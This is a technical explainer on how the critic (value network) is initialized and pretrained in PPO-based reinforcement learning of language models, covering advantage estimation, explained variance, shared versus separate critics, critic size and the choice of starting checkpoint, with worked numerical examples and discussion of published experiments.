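# Initializing and Pretraining the Critic for Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

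## What the critic does in PPO and why its starting weights matter

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that lets a model act, scores the outcome, and makes the actions that led to good outcomes more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers later adopted it to train language models on human feedback, and most early pipelines for this used it.

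A PPO run usually trains two networks. One is the language model, called the policy or actor. The other is the critic, also called the value network or value model, which reads a partly written response and predicts, as a single number, the reward that the finished response will receive. PPO then compares this prediction with what happened, and the difference determines whether each token becomes more or less likely.

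The critic is typically also a language model, with its output layer replaced by a value head that produces a single number per token. Its starting weights can come from a reward model, the supervised policy, a base model, or a critic from an earlier run. It can also be trained before the policy's first update. The choice of starting weights and the decision whether to pretrain both affect the critic's early predictions, which in turn affect PPO's first updates to the policy.

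### One response, one reward

A language model responds to a prompt $x$ by writing tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ (words or word fragments) one at a time. The state at step $t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, and the action is the next token, $y_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, assigns to that token. Appending a given token to a given prefix always produces the same next state, so the only randomness comes from sampling tokens from the policy.

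The reward $R$ normally arrives once, after the last token. For problems with a checkable answer, it comes from a verifier, a rule or program that scores the finished response. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier for competition mathematics that scores only the final answer, assigning +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

No program can check whether a response is helpful, so developers use a reward model, a network trained on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the pipeline that became standard. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations that people had written, which produced the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) policy. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and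 OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the SFT policy further with PPO, using the reward model to score each finished response.

OpenAI also subtracted a small penalty at every token for moving away from the SFT policy. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With this penalty, the reward no longer comes only at the end. The formulas below still use only the final reward, because the penalty is zero as long as the policy equals the SFT policy, and Yuan and colleagues removed it.

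### What the critic has to predict

The return from a prefix is the total reward that follows it. With one final reward and no discounting (no shrinking of rewards that lie further in the future), the return from every prefix of a response is the same number, $R$. The value of a prefix is the average of $R$ over all the ways in which the policy might finish from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R \mid s_t]$$

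The superscript marks the policy, because the value of a prefix depends on which policy completes it. Suppose a model is halfway through a math problem, scored +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and has just made a sign error. If the policy corrects the error and reaches the right answer in three out of four completions, the value of the prefix is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. If a weaker policy recovers only once in four tries, the same prefix has a value of −0.5. Training changes the policy, so it also changes the value the critic should predict. Once the first policy recovers nine times out of ten, the value is 0.8, and a critic that still outputs 0.5 is wrong.

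A reward model learns something else. For a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that the labeler preferred and a response $y_l$ that the labeler rejected, its training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. No policy appears in this loss: the score of a response does not depend on which model wrote it. No unfinished response appears in it either. As Yuan and colleagues stress, training fits the score at the end token only, so the numbers that the same network gives at earlier positions are a by-product that nobody asked for.

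The reward model's scores also have no fixed zero point, because the loss contains only a difference of scores. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged. OpenAI set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged 0. A critic has to predict the return in the units of the run's reward. If the reward model also supplies $R$, its units are at least right at the final token, but if a verifier supplies $R$, there is no reason for the units to match at any token.

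Still, the reward model and the critic have the same architecture, a language model that outputs a single number, so the reward model's weights can be copied directly into the critic. OpenAI initialized InstructGPT's value function this way, and others followed. Yuan and colleagues attribute to this practice a bias that makes long chains of thought collapse in length.

### How predictions turn into updates

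The critic learns by regression. For critic weights $\phi$ and a target $\hat V_t$, the value loss is

$$L^{VF}(\phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat V_t\big)^2$$

averaged over the tokens in a batch. The simplest target is the observed return $R$. In a long response the critic rarely sees the same prefix twice, so it never observes the average that it should predict, only single outcomes. Squared error copes with this, because the number with the smallest average squared distance to a set of outcomes is their mean. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, make the limits of that precise: noise in the returns leaves the best prediction where it was, but it enlarges the critic's gradients, and its share grows as the predictions improve.

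The policy needs a judgment on each token. Its raw material is the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward right after token $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which work on language models commonly sets to 1. Since $r_t$ is zero until the last token, $\delta_t$ is for most of the response just the jump in the critic's prediction when token $t$ arrives. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the value there is 0.

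The advantage of a token is the amount by which it beats the policy's own average from that prefix. Nobody can observe it directly. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, estimate it by adding up the temporal-difference errors from token $t$ onward, with weights that shrink:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

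This is generalized advantage estimation, GAE. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the sum effectively looks. At $\lambda = 0$ only the immediate jump counts. At $\lambda = 1$, with $\gamma = 1$, every prediction except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum collapses:

$$\hat A_t = \big(V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)\big) + \dots + \big(R - V_\phi(s_T)\big) = R - V_\phi(s_t)$$

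A made-up response of four tokens that ends with $R = +1$ shows the difference:

| Token | Critic's prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.44 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The critic's prediction fell from 0.5 to 0.4 after the second token, so at $\lambda = 0$ PPO would make that token less likely. At $\lambda = 1$ PPO would make it more likely, because the response succeeded and the critic had predicted less than full success. Using $\lambda = 0$ helps if the token was a real misstep, which the final reward doesn't show, but it makes a good token less likely if the critic was wrong.

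How much harm an inaccurate critic does therefore depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the only prediction in the formula is $V_\phi(s_t)$, which is fixed before the policy picks token $t$. An error in it shifts the advantage of every possible next token by the same amount, so it adds noise to the policy gradient but averages out over many samples. When $\lambda < 1$, the formula also includes predictions for later prefixes, which depend on the token the policy picked. Errors in these predictions don't cancel, so they bias the gradient no matter how many samples are averaged. According to the 2015 GAE paper, $\lambda < 1$ introduces bias only when the value function is inaccurate.

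Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the advantage high variance because it sums many random terms. On simulated walking robots, the 2015 experiments did best with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99, and Yuan and colleagues describe 0.95 as the default that language-model training inherited. But the robots collected rewards at every step. In text with one final reward, $R$ enters a token's advantage with weight $\lambda^{T-t}$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, that weight is about 0.6 percent for a token 100 tokens from the end, and around 5 × 10⁻²³ for one 1,000 tokens from the end. For nearly all of a long response, then, the advantage at the default setting depends almost entirely on the critic's own predictions.

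PPO feeds these advantages into its clipped objective, which it maximizes:

$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the tokens in the batch, and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20 percent if its advantage is positive, or fallen by more than 20 percent if its advantage is negative. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a token whose probability has moved in the opposite direction from the one its advantage favors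 still contributes a gradient that corrects it.

The 2017 PPO paper shows why policy updates need some limit. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, with one task pulling the average below the random policy's score. But clipping only limits how far a batch moves the policy. The sign of $\hat A_t$ determines the direction, so if the critic gets the sign wrong, PPO still moves the policy the wrong way, only in small steps.

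### Explained variance

The usual single number for a critic's quality is explained variance,

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for. Take four responses, of which the first succeeds and the rest fail, so that the returns are +1, −1, −1, −1. Their mean is −0.5 and their variance is 0.75.

| Predictions for the four responses | Errors R − V | Var(R − V) | Explained variance |
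|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, −0.5, −1, −1 | 0.5, −0.5, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.83 |
| −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| −1, 0, 0, 1 | 2, −1, −1, −2 | 2.25 | −2 |

The critic in the last row predicts the lowest value for the successful response and the highest for a failed one. At $\lambda = 1$ the errors in the table are the advantages, so this critic gives PPO advantages with three times the variance that a constant prediction would give. The critic in the first row cuts that variance to a sixth.

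Explained variance doesn't measure constant error, because shifting every prediction by the same amount leaves the variance unchanged. If every prediction in the first row were 5 too high, explained variance would still be 0.83, and only the value loss would show the problem.

A perfect critic does not usually reach 1 either. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, break the measure into its parts. Let $S$ be the variance of the true values across prefixes, $E$ the variance of the critic's error, and $N$ the randomness in how a response turns out from a given prefix. Then

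$$EV = \frac{S - E}{S + N}$$

With $E = 0$ this is $S/(S+N)$, which is below 1 whenever the same prefix can still lead to success or failure. The sign is easier to interpret than the size, because explained variance is positive exactly when the critic's error varies less than the true values do. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a paper on training language models to use tools, reports an explained variance of 0.52 for a critic at the 7-billion-parameter scale and 0.48 at the 3-billion scale just before the policy began to change. By the end of training, these had risen to 0.79 and 0.76.

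Methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are a practical counterpart to the constant predictor in the middle row. They do without a critic by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing each reward with their average. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 this way, but that interest has recently returned. In the paper's more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, PPO generally did better than GRPO when each update used few responses, and GRPO matched or beat PPO with larger batches. On longer and more complex tasks, GRPO needed even larger batches to catch up. The math runs used a pretrained critic, so they don't show how PPO would have performed without that pretraining.

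### A capable policy can lose what it has

Yuan and colleagues note that in classical reinforcement learning, the policy and the value function both typically start from random weights. A simulated robot that can't yet walk has no skill to lose from bad advantage estimates, and the two networks can improve together. A language model enters PPO after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, often already able to solve a fair share of the training problems, so most arbitrary changes to its policy make it worse.

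The damage from an inaccurate critic can also last after the critic improves. PPO only reinforces what the policy samples, so if the first updates make a useful habit rare, such as checking an intermediate result, PPO will have few chances to reinforce it in later rollouts (the sampled responses and their rewards). The critic may then become quite accurate while the policy remains worse than it was. This is the reason to train the critic alone before the first policy update, as Zhou and colleagues do for 30 steps in all their runs.

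Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a few dozen examples of long reasoning and then trained it with ordinary PPO. Its scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, fell as soon as PPO training started and ended at 5.6 percent. The same setup reached 41.9 percent with a pretrained critic and a separate $\lambda$ for each network. Only the pretrained critic concerns the starting point, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to initialization.

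Pan and colleagues tested more directly whether the critic's errors harm training. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, explained variance stayed low for roughly the first 150 steps, while gradients were large and the success rate was unstable. This is weak evidence against the critic, since almost everything is poor early in training. So they took a critic that had finished learning on FrozenLake, a small grid game, and added random noise to its outputs. Performance fell steadily as the noise grew, and it collapsed completely at a standard deviation of 10, compared with typical values of around 0.5. The experiment shows that critic errors cause worse performance, though only for random errors in a small game. A critic that starts from the wrong weights may instead have systematic errors, which a larger batch does not average away when $\lambda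 < 1$.

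## Sharing the policy's network or training a separate critic

At its last layer, a language model has turned each prefix into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$. The policy multiplies $h_t$ by a large matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the token probabilities. A value head needs only one row of weights $w$ and a bias $b$:

$$V(s_t) = w \cdot h_t + b$$

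A developer can attach this head to the policy's network and get both the policy's and the critic's outputs from a single forward pass, or train a separate critic network with its own weights.

### What each option costs

Sharing costs almost no memory. In the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the hidden state has 1,280 numbers, so the value head adds 1,281 parameters.

A separate critic is another model to train, and training a model takes far more memory than running it. OpenAI's InstructGPT runs kept 16-bit weights, 32-bit master copies of them, and the two running averages per weight that the Adam optimizer needs. Adding 16-bit gradients brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter critic before it processes any text. A frozen reward model of the same size needs 14 GB. The critic must also run forward and backward over every response.

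Sharing has a different cost, which falls on the policy. One set of weights $\theta$ now has to serve two losses, so training minimizes their sum, $-L^{CLIP} + c\,L^{VF}$, where $c$ sets the weight of the value loss. For a single token, the value loss contributes this gradient:

$$c\,\big(V(s_t) - \hat V_t\big)\; w^{\top} \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial \theta}$$

The policy computes its token probabilities from the same $h_t$, so a step that changes $h_t$ to improve the value prediction also changes those probabilities, whether or not the text gets better. PPO's clipping doesn't prevent this, because it only cuts off gradients from the policy term. The value loss can keep moving a token's probability after it has already changed by 20 percent. The value loss's gradient also grows with the prediction error, which is usually largest at the start of a run, when changes can do the most harm to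 the policy.

The coefficient $c$ matters much more in a shared network, where a low $c$ slows the critic's learning and a high one disturbs the policy more. With a separate critic, it makes little difference because Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of OpenAI's early summarization work, uses a separate critic and sets $c$ to 0.1.

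### From a shared network to a separate one

An early example of sharing is *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which used PPO to train the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue text in a given style and to summarize. The critic shared the policy's network, while the reward model was a separate network with a randomly initialized linear head. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduced the learning curves of OpenAI's released code, describes the critic as a value head on the policy that outputs one number per token. The code initializes the head's weights and bias to zero.

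This setup worked on short texts. In the style tasks, the policy wrote 24 tokens. After it was trained on 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its output to that of the same model without reinforcement learning 88 percent of the time for positive sentiment and 86 percent for vivid description. These results don't show whether sharing the network hurt performance, because the comparison didn't include a policy trained with a separate critic.

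A year later OpenAI gave the critic its own network. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They say they used separate parameters to prevent value updates from "partially destroying the pretrained policy early in training".

Stiennon and colleagues support this with an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system to see how much it matters. They compare a critic that has its own parameters with the shared network of the 2019 work. The policy trained with the separate critic reached a higher reward. They call the result clear, though they show it only as reward curves.

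The ablation is good evidence that the separate setup worked better overall, but weaker evidence for the stated reason, that it did less damage to the policy. The separate critic also had a full second network to learn with. In the main runs, it started from the reward model, which a shared network can't do without giving up the policy's own weights. The description of the ablation doesn't specify whether the separate critic started from the reward model there too. Reward curves alone can't show whether the improvement came from these advantages or from less damage to the policy, and the reward came from a reward model, not from people judging the summaries.

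### The head's first weights and its first predictions

A new value head is untrained, so its first predictions depend on the initial values of $w$ and $b$. If both are zero, every prediction is zero.

In a shared network, zero weights also limit how much the value loss changes the shared layers early in training. The gradient above contains $w$ as a factor, so at $w = 0$ the value loss changes only the head in the first update. Adam changes each of the head's weights by roughly the learning rate per step, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ in the 2019 style tasks, so the value loss's influence on the shared layers grows gradually. The formula doesn't show how much this helped in practice.

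If each weight in the head is drawn at random with standard deviation $\sigma$, the prediction for a given prefix has standard deviation $\sigma \lVert h_t \rVert$ across draws, where $\lVert h_t \rVert$ is the Euclidean length of the hidden state. OpenAI initialized its reward heads with $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in $h_t$, so $\sigma$ is 0.028 for $d = 1{,}280$. If the entries are around 1 in size, the length is about $\sqrt{d}$ and the predictions have a standard deviation of about 1.

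The 2020 paper gives this number as $1/(d+1)$, which both reproductions describe as a typo because the code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. The two values are consistent if the paper's is a variance and the code's is a standard deviation. Entering 0.028 as a variance produces predictions with a standard deviation of about 6.

A spread of 1 is already large when a verifier assigns +1 or −1. Suppose half the responses succeed, so the returns have a variance of 1. A zero head has an explained variance of 0. If a random head's predictions vary across responses with a standard deviation of 1 and are independent of the outcome, the variance of $R - V$ is 1 + 1 = 2, and explained variance is −1. In practice, part of the random prediction is usually an offset common to all prefixes, because their hidden states are similar, and this offset doesn't affect explained variance.

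If a critic is copied from a reward model, including the head, its initial value estimates partway through a response are the reward model's outputs there. Huang and colleagues found that these outputs were almost always negative before the final token. In their example, a 1-billion-parameter reward model outputs −4.87 at the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the last. The table shows how an initial value estimate of −4.87 would affect a run with rewards of ±1.

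| Value head at the start | Prediction | Advantage after success, λ = 1 | Advantage after failure, λ = 1 | Average value loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Random, one standard deviation above zero | +1 | 0 | −2 | 1.0 |
| Copied from the reward model, first token | −4.87 | +5.87 | +3.87 | 12.4 |

In the last row, the token gets a positive advantage even when the response fails. Many PPO implementations, including both reproductions, subtract the batch mean from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes an error that is the same for every token, but not one that changes over the course of a response.

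At $\lambda = 0.95$, the difference between zero and random weights is larger. With a zero head, a token 100 tokens from the end has an advantage of about ±0.006, which is tiny but has the right sign. If a random head's predictions were independent from token to token, they would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1, roughly 170 times the size of that advantage. The real noise is smaller because neighboring prefixes have similar hidden states, but it still makes a random head a poor basis for the first policy update.

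Before training, a developer can sample responses and measure the mean and standard deviation of a new value head's outputs in minutes. OpenAI's 2019 code took the same measurement on the reward model, then rescaled its outputs to mean 0 and variance 1.

### How large the critic has to be

A separate critic can be any size, while one that shares the policy's network must be as large as the policy. In an early example from OpenAI, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* used the same 6-billion-parameter value function to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The critic had about 3 percent as many parameters as the largest policy.

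OpenAI gives two reasons for not using a larger critic. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable, which made them worse starting points for the critic. They would also have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to "equally strong PPO models", but OpenAI gives no numbers for this. The main runs varied the policy's size and kept the critic's size fixed, so they show that a small critic can work with a large policy, but not whether a larger critic would have worked better.

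Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, varied the size of the critic. They trained Qwen3 base models on math problems with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens. In their simplest comparison, they shrank the critic and kept the PPO objective the same. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a 0.6-billion critic improved on its starting point but did worse than with a full-size critic. A single 1.7-billion critic was enough for the 8-billion policy but did not give reliable training for a 14-billion policy, for which a 4-billion critic worked.

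Liu and colleagues then tried averaging two small critics. This barely helped, because both started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same data, so their predictions were nearly identical. They got a clearer gain by splitting the responses to each prompt between the critics, so that each trained on different ones. Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics were then enough to train the 14-billion-parameter policy.

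The paper's main result is a gain of about 3 percent over ordinary PPO for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies, with about 20 percent less peak memory. That gain can't be credited to small critics alone, because the full method also ignores the advantages of the 20 percent of tokens on which the two critics agree most and excludes the 20 percent on which they disagree most from a term that rewards varied output. The published settings list only one random seed, and Liu and colleagues want to test more. Larger critics still gave better policies within this method, and Liu and colleagues recommend using the largest that fits in memory.

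A small critic looks even better in Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. They trained a 7-billion reasoning model on math problems and changed the size of the critic while keeping the method the same. The scores are averages over five math benchmarks:

| Training of the 7-billion policy | Critic | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 52.49 |
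| Ordinary PPO | Value at every token | 56.44 |
| SPPO | 7 billion, one value per prompt | 58.11 |
| SPPO | 1.5 billion, one value per prompt | 58.56 |

The two SPPO runs are best treated as a tie because they differ by less than half a point, and the larger critic did better on two of the five benchmarks.

More importantly, SPPO's critic has an easier task than a critic that values every prefix. It reads only the prompt and predicts how likely the policy is to solve the problem. SPPO subtracts this prediction from the reward and gives every token in the response the same advantage. Because the critic doesn't have to detect errors in a partial solution, the result doesn't show that 1.5 billion parameters would be enough for a critic that does.

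Even on this easier task, the critic's predictions were rough. Wang and colleagues compared them with the policy's actual success rate on 200 prompts and found a correlation of 0.64. For problems that the policy almost never solved, the critic predicted about a 50 percent chance of success. A rough baseline can be enough in SPPO because, as in ordinary PPO at $\lambda = 1$, the baseline's errors don't bias the policy gradient.

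Replacing a 7-billion-parameter critic with a 1.5-billion-parameter one cuts trained parameters by 39 percent, but Wang and colleagues measured only a 12.8 percent drop in memory use. This is probably partly because their run with the larger critic already moved the policy's weights and optimizer state out of GPU memory when they weren't in use.

### Choosing between them today

Memory remains the main argument for sharing. *Knowing When to Ask*, the 2026 tool-use paper, uses a backbone shared between the critic and the policy. But a separate critic now needs less memory than it did in 2020, when it was as large as the policy. At an estimated 16 bytes per parameter, the training state takes about 24 GB for a 1.5-billion-parameter critic, compared with 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter one.

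A separate network also lets the critic have its own learning rate, which isn't possible in layers it shares with the policy. Liu and colleagues trained their critics at a rate of 10⁻⁵ and their policies at 10⁻⁶, and Wang and colleagues gave the critic a rate at least five times the policy's.

Separation matters even more when the critic is trained before the first policy update. A separate critic can learn from the policy's responses for as long as necessary without changing the policy. With a shared network, the developer either lets this training change the policy or freezes the shared layers and trains only the head. In the GPT-2 example, freezing the shared layers leaves 1,281 trainable parameters, which take as input hidden states that the model developed for predicting the next token.

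A separate critic is therefore the better default for long reasoning, at full size if memory allows. The direct evidence against sharing comes from an experiment on short summaries, so a shared critic that performs well in a trial run need not be replaced. The results for small critics should be applied more cautiously when $\lambda$ is below 1, because the critic's errors then bias the updates. Liu and colleagues' published settings for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter policies use $\lambda = 1$, and SPPO never uses predictions for later prefixes, so those runs didn't have that bias.

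## Choosing the starting checkpoint: reward model, supervised policy or base model

A separate critic is a whole language model, so developers start from a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) instead of random weights. They copy the checkpoint, attach a value head and continue training. The checkpoint is usually the reward model, the SFT policy or the base model (the language model straight after pretraining). It can also be a critic from an earlier run. The method in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) freezes and recalibrates a critic from an ordinary PPO run.

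Stiennon et al. and Huang et al. both built their reward models by adding a scalar head to the SFT model and training it on human comparisons. Huang et al. trained for a single pass over 92,858 pairs of summaries. A critic initialized from such a reward model therefore starts from the SFT model plus this extra training. Which of the two is the better starting point depends on whether the extra training helps the critic predict returns from unfinished text.

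### The case for the reward model

When a reward model supplies $R$, the critic must predict that model's score. A copy of the reward model already produces numbers on roughly the right scale, and its layers detect features that raters care about, such as whether a summary leaves out the main point. A critic with a fresh head has to learn the scale and the features from rollouts, each of which yields only one score.

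Preference training fits the reward model's score only after the marker that ends the response, and PPO never uses the critic's output there, which weakens the argument about scale. In the example summary from Huang and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter reward model outputs 0.65 after the end marker, 0.24 one token earlier and −1.83 one token before that. If the critic is a copy of this model, PPO uses the 0.24 and the −1.83 but not the 0.65.

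The argument about features is stronger, because a few updates to the head can put useful features on a new scale. How useful they are depends on the reward model. On held-out comparisons, the reward models that Huang and colleagues trained picked the summary that people preferred 63 percent of the time at 1 billion parameters and 69 percent at 6.9 billion. The smallest model agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40 percent of the time, which is below chance, while the two larger ones agreed 73 and 77 percent of the time. A critic copied from the smallest model would start with features of doubtful value.

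Accuracy on comparisons is also not enough on its own to choose a reward-model checkpoint. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter reward models for 1,000 steps. After 200 steps, accuracy was already about as high as after a full pass over the data, but PPO from the 200-step model gave unsatisfactory results. In their setup the same reward model both scores the responses and initializes the critic, so we can't tell which role caused the failure.

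### The case for the policy's own checkpoint

The value of a prefix depends on what the policy will write next, which a language model's hidden state is used to predict. Suppose a policy solving an equation has a 30 percent chance of dropping a minus sign in its next token, and its answer will be wrong if it does and right otherwise. With rewards of ±1, the value just before that token is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. The policy's output layer computes the 30 percent from the hidden state, so a critic that starts as a copy of the policy has this information from the first step. A reward model learns from finished text, where the minus sign is already present or missing, so its training does not require it to estimate that probability.

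A reward model that starts from the SFT model has this information too, unless preference training erodes it. Zheng and colleagues guarded against this by adding a next-token loss on the preferred responses, with a weight of 1, to the comparison loss. The added loss makes their reward models better starting points than ones trained on comparisons alone, and also more similar to an SFT model.

The SFT model and the base model haven't learned to score prefixes either. If the value head is initialized to zero, a critic built from either one first predicts 0 at every position, which is wrong but doesn't favor any part of the response. A critic copied from a reward model typically starts with negative predictions that rise toward the end of the response. Yuan and colleagues blame this pattern for the collapse of long chains of thought.

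A project that scores responses with a verifier may not have a reward model, and training one requires preference data and compute. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, reports that training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 9 hours on 8 GPUs, and the reinforcement learning run took 65 hours on 8 GPUs. Training the reward model only to initialize the critic would add 72 GPU-hours to a run of 520, or about 14 percent.

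Choosing between the SFT model and the base model is simpler, because the argument about predicting the policy's next token supports using whichever checkpoint the policy starts from. If the policy starts from the SFT model and the critic starts from the base model, the critic has never trained on the response format and has to learn it from rollouts.

### Practice from 2020 to 2024

Starting the critic from the reward model was standard in OpenAI's published work. Stiennon and colleagues did so without giving a reason, and kept the reward model, policy and critic at the same size. The InstructGPT team also started the critic from the reward model two years later.

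*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports which checkpoint the reward model itself started from. For what the paper calls mostly historical reasons, OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that it had fine-tuned on public question-answering and reasoning datasets. Starting the reward model from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model gave similar results, though OpenAI gives no numbers. Since the critic was a copy of the reward model, this suggests that the checkpoint used before preference training mattered little for the critic too.

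In their 2024 reproduction of the summarization work, Huang and colleagues still initialized the critic from the reward model. Citing research from 2023, they write that this can "greatly improve initial gradients to the policy" and reduce how far the policy drifts during training. They also say that training turns the copied critic into something like a reward model for every token. To illustrate this, they plot rewards and values along a single summary, where the reward model's score of 4.50 appears at the end marker and every other token has only a small KL penalty.

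By 2024, initializing the critic from the reward model had become standard advice. *OpenRLHF* (2024), the paper on a widely used open-source training library, lists it among its tricks for stable PPO. It also recommends freezing the policy at the beginning so that the critic can adapt first, and giving the critic a higher learning rate than the policy. The advice on initialization applies to runs in which a reward model supplies $R$. Library defaults change between versions, so anyone setting up a run should check the configuration to see which checkpoint the critic starts from.

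In these papers, "warm-up" usually refers to the learning rate. OpenAI raised the InstructGPT learning rate over the first 10 of about 500 iterations, and Zheng and colleagues did so over the first 10 percent of steps. The policy is already changing during this time, but more slowly. Critic warm-up, as the term is used here, is a separate step during which the policy is frozen. A paper that mentions one kind of warm-up has not necessarily used the other.

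### Direct comparisons of starting checkpoints

Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the effect of initialization on this kind of training was still unexplored. They doubted that the critic should start from the reward model, because a critic has to give feedback at every step, whereas a reward model scores the whole response. Their test used a 7-billion-parameter Chinese policy and 28,000 queries, 20,000 about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. Their standard recipe, PPO-max, starts the critic from the reward model and trains it before PPO begins. In one variant, they started the critic from the SFT model with a randomly initialized head. In another, they trained only the critic until its value loss approached zero, then began updating the policy.

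Critics initialized from the reward model and from the SFT model converged to similar results. The choice affected only numerical stability early in training. Zheng and colleagues conclude that PPO can fit the value function from either start. Pretraining the critic made optimization more stable, and they recommend it as a general replacement for learning-rate warm-up.

This is weaker evidence for a tie than it sounds. Zheng and colleagues show only training curves, without final scores, and they ended their exploratory runs once they had seen enough to compare methods. They built the variants on PPO-max but don't say whether the critic initialized from the SFT model was also pretrained. If it was, pretraining may have closed any gap between the critics before policy training began. Their reward model was also unusually close to an SFT model because its training included a next-token loss.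 They also warn that reward curves can look good even when human and GPT-4 evaluations show no improvement in the responses.

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), from the team behind a Chinese family of open models, also compares a critic started from the reward model with one started from the SFT model, but reaches a different conclusion. The critic started from the reward model had higher value loss in the first iterations. After about 20 iterations, its loss was consistently lower and the policy earned higher rewards. The team suggests that the higher early loss reflects the difference between scoring responses and predicting returns, and that the later advantage comes from having learned more about what makes a response good.

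The later advantage fits the argument about features. InternLM2's critic was initialized with the reward model's layers but not its linear head, so the advantage can't come from copied scores. InternLM2's standard recipe also trains the critic for 50 iterations before the policy changes. If the critic learned at the same pace in the comparison, the 20 bad iterations would pass during this warm-up, while the policy was still frozen. It is unclear from the report whether both critics in the comparison had the warm-up. The comparison again measured success by the score of the reward model, which had also supplied the winning critic's layers.

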